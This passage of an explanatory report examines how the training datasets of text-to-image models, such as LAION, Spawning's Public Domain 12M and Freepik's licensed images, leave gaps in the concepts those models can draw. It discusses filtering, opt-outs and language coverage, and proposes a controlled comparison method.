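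Gokaslan and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 2 on random parts of LAION and found that general image quality didn't suffer until they had cut the training set from 1.1 billion images to one million. This is compatible with the finding that models need many images of each concept, because the quality scores compare the overall statistics of generated and real images for everyday captions. A model could lose thousands of rare concepts with little change in its scores. For example, a concept with 1,000 pictures among 1.1 billion would have about nine in a random sample of 10 million, far below the few hundred that Verma and colleagues found necessary for faces and styles.

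*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the smallest of these collections, 12.4 million images whose copyright has expired or whose owners have given up their rights. Spawning, the company behind the collection, made it the basis of a generator named Public Diffusion (*The Making of PD12M*). In *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Jordan Meyer says that a review of the data turned up about 10 corgis, so the model has no real chance of understanding a prompt for one. This was a prediction about a model still in training, not a test result, but it fits the thresholds of Verma and colleagues. Meyer also mentions research suggesting that about 600 images are enough to teach a model a new concept fully.

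Public Diffusion's developers left out modern art styles so that artists could add their own style through fine-tuning without other living artists' work appearing in the images.

Using a different source of images can also fill gaps. Spawning gathered 23.1 million images from museums, libraries and archives, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post sightings of plants and animals. iNaturalist has many pictures of wild birds but few of corgis. A model trained on Spawning's collection might therefore draw a tropical kingbird, one of the rarest concepts in the web collections, better than a model trained on far more pictures, but nobody has reported testing this.

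Commercial picture libraries have a different bias. F Lite, a 10-billion-parameter model released in April 2025, was trained on 80 million licensed images, according to Neowin's *Freepik drops F Lite, an AI image generator*. The picture library Freepik, one of its makers, finds it especially strong in illustrations and vector graphics and attributes this to the training data. Freepik's *F Lite* also lists weaknesses, including intricate scenes and short prompts. Long training captions may cause the trouble with short prompts, since Zeng and colleagues produced the same weakness by training on them.

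None of these collections is entirely free of the web's influence. CommonCanvas's text encoder and BLIP-2 were both trained on LAION data, and Florence-2, which captioned Spawning's images, was trained on copyrighted material. A developer who changes the images but keeps such a captioning model still depends on what that model can name.

### What filters remove

Spawning began with about 38 million images and kept a third of them. It described its filtering in enough detail to show where the process can create a gap.

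| What the filters removed | What a model might lack as a result |
|---|---|
| Scans showing only text, about 8.7 million images | Printed and handwritten pages |
| Images smaller than 256 × 256 pixels | Subjects that survive mainly as small, old files |
| Images that a classifier rated as sexual, and photographic nudity that isn't art | Unclothed bodies, and perhaps some anatomy |
| The lower half of images by aesthetic score | Things that people photograph plainly or badly |
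| Names of artists still living after 1954, from the captions only | A way to ask for those artists' styles by name |

Every entry in the second column is a guess, because Meyer and colleagues didn't train models with and without each filter. The filters also differ greatly in how many images they remove. The checks for nudity and offensive material flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images, or under 19,000. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to their choice of well-moderated sources, and the same checks would presumably remove much more from a raw web collection.

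The aesthetic filter probably matters most. Spawning chose the score cutoff to match the size of CC-12M, not to remove only pictures that were useless for training. A smaller version keeps only the best-rated tenth. A concept with 1,000 pictures spread evenly over the scores would have about 500 left in the main collection and 100 in the small one. The actual losses are uneven. The top tenth of the score range has 3.3 million images and the lowest tenth that Spawning kept has 1.3 million, though each should hold the same number. Other steps, such as removing scans and duplicates, had evidently already taken out more of the low-scoring pictures.

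Such a filter could easily remove a combination while leaving both its parts. Good portraits of cats and carefully lit studio pictures of hackers would pass, but a blurred phone picture of a cat with its paws on a keyboard might not.

Owners' opt-outs can have a similar effect. Spawning keeps a register of web addresses whose owners don't want their pictures used for training. None of the images in Spawning's own collection was on the register in October 2024, but 25.4 percent of the addresses in CC-3M were, according to an analysis that Meyer and colleagues cite. A developer who respects the register would lose about a quarter of CC-3M. The lost images would probably be disproportionately the work of professional photographers and illustrators, who have more reason to sign up than people who post holiday snaps.

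### Languages and cultures

Fewer than half of LAION-5B's captions are in English. Developers often train on the English part, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, and so discard every picture captioned in another language. Bohacek and colleagues' reference sample was also in English, so their method couldn't reveal anything described only in other languages.

*Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) introduces a test for the gap between languages. The test prompts a model with the English name of a tangible thing, then with its translation, and compares the two sets of images. If the English word produces the right thing and the translation doesn't, the model has learned what the thing looks like but not the translated word for it. Translating the prompt into English is enough to fix this failure, so the developer needs no new pictures.

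The test compares languages using things that both can name. It is less suited to things found mainly in one culture, for which English may have no ordinary word or only a borrowed one. Rege and colleagues give the example of banku, a Ghanaian dish. Even when given an explanation in English, the model produced only a generic dumpling, so it apparently lacked training pictures of banku and not just the word.

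Results from recognition models trained on 100 billion pairs suggest that more web data may help with the second kind of gap. Openly licensed data may make it worse, however. Meyer and colleagues warn that digitised public-domain material over-represents Western countries and older periods, because it depends on which institutions have scanned their holdings. A collection free of copyright problems can therefore contain very few images of West African cooking, for example.

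### What a fair comparison would need

Most of the models compared so far differ in several ways. F Lite and Stable Diffusion, for example, have different training pictures, captions, networks and training budgets, and any of these could explain a difference between their gaps. Three studies come close to a fair comparison, which would change only the pictures and keep the same network, captioning model, number of images and length of training.

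Gokaslan and colleagues trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on 90 million LAION images, replacing the original captions with new ones from BLIP-2. This model can be compared with the one trained on 67 million Flickr images, which also had BLIP-2 captions. Replacing LAION's captions didn't worsen results on everyday photographs, but it made them clearly worse on test images from a web collection, in categories such as faces and paintings. The Flickr model was weak in the same categories, so its captions may explain part of a weakness that looks like a lack of pictures. However, the measure compares whole sets of images and can't show which concepts are missing. Gokaslan and colleagues also suspect that it favours models trained on LAION's style of text.

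*Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a similar experiment that compares three training sets for a network of 600 million parameters: the web collection LensArt with its original captions, LensArt with long generated captions half the time, and another collection, SSTK, with its original captions. LensArt with long captions gave the best results. But the study didn't test SSTK with long captions, so the ranking doesn't show which collection has the better pictures.

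Zeng and colleagues came closest to comparing these gaps by training a separate model on each of 12 collections, all captioned by the same model. Two of the collections were made for text rendering, but only the model trained on one of them, TextAtlas, learned to draw long passages of text. Since the network and the captioning model were the same, the difference must have come from the pictures. The collections vary in size, so a model trained on a small one saw each picture more often, but that can hardly explain such a specific ability. However, the tests measured broad skills and didn't cover particular concepts or pairs.

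What is still missing is a comparison whose prompts depend on what each collection lacks. It could work like this:

1. Take the same number of images from two collections, and have one model caption them all.
2. Search the images for a long list of pairs, with people checking a sample. Keep pairs whose parts are common in both collections.
3. Sort out the pairs that occur only in collection A (call them *P*) and those that occur only in collection B (*Q*).
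4. Train the same network several times on each collection, since results can vary a lot between runs.
5. Draw many images for every pair, and have people judge them without knowing which model made them.

If *s* is a model's success rate, the effect of having seen a pair is

*D* = ½ · [ (*s*_A(*P*) − *s*_B(*P*)) + (*s*_B(*Q*) − *s*_A(*Q*)) ]

Suppose model A succeeds on 70 percent of *P* and 50 percent of *Q*, and model B on 45 percent of *P* and 65 percent of *Q*. Then *D* is (25 + 15) / 2 = 20 percentage points. If one model is better at everything by a fixed amount, its advantage cancels out. The difficulty of the prompts also cancels out, because both models get the same ones. A *D* near zero would mean that the missing pairs hardly matter and that models fail on them for other reasons.

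This would be expensive but feasible. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 controlled experiments, mostly on small images, and each took an average of a little over 2,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The second step may be harder, because automatic searches miss pictures and captions leave out some of what the pictures show.

Outsiders can't check the training data of the leading models. Zeng and colleagues point out that most developers who release a model's weights don't release its training data, and few disclose even the data's sources or size. Without the data, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model that fails to draw a hacker cat lacked pictures of one, or whether a model that succeeds combined two concepts it had learned or had trained on hundreds of hacker cats. When a new version fixes an old failure, the cause could be new pictures, better captions or reinforcement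 learning.

Published data can become unsearchable too. LAION consists of web addresses and captions rather than pictures, and many of the addresses no longer work. Gokaslan and colleagues could obtain only 1.1 billion of about two billion images. LAION later withdrew the original collection because it contained images of child sexual abuse, so Bohacek and colleagues had to sample a filtered replacement. Finding a hacker cat today would still prove that LAION contained one, but if a search finds none, the picture may have since disappeared.
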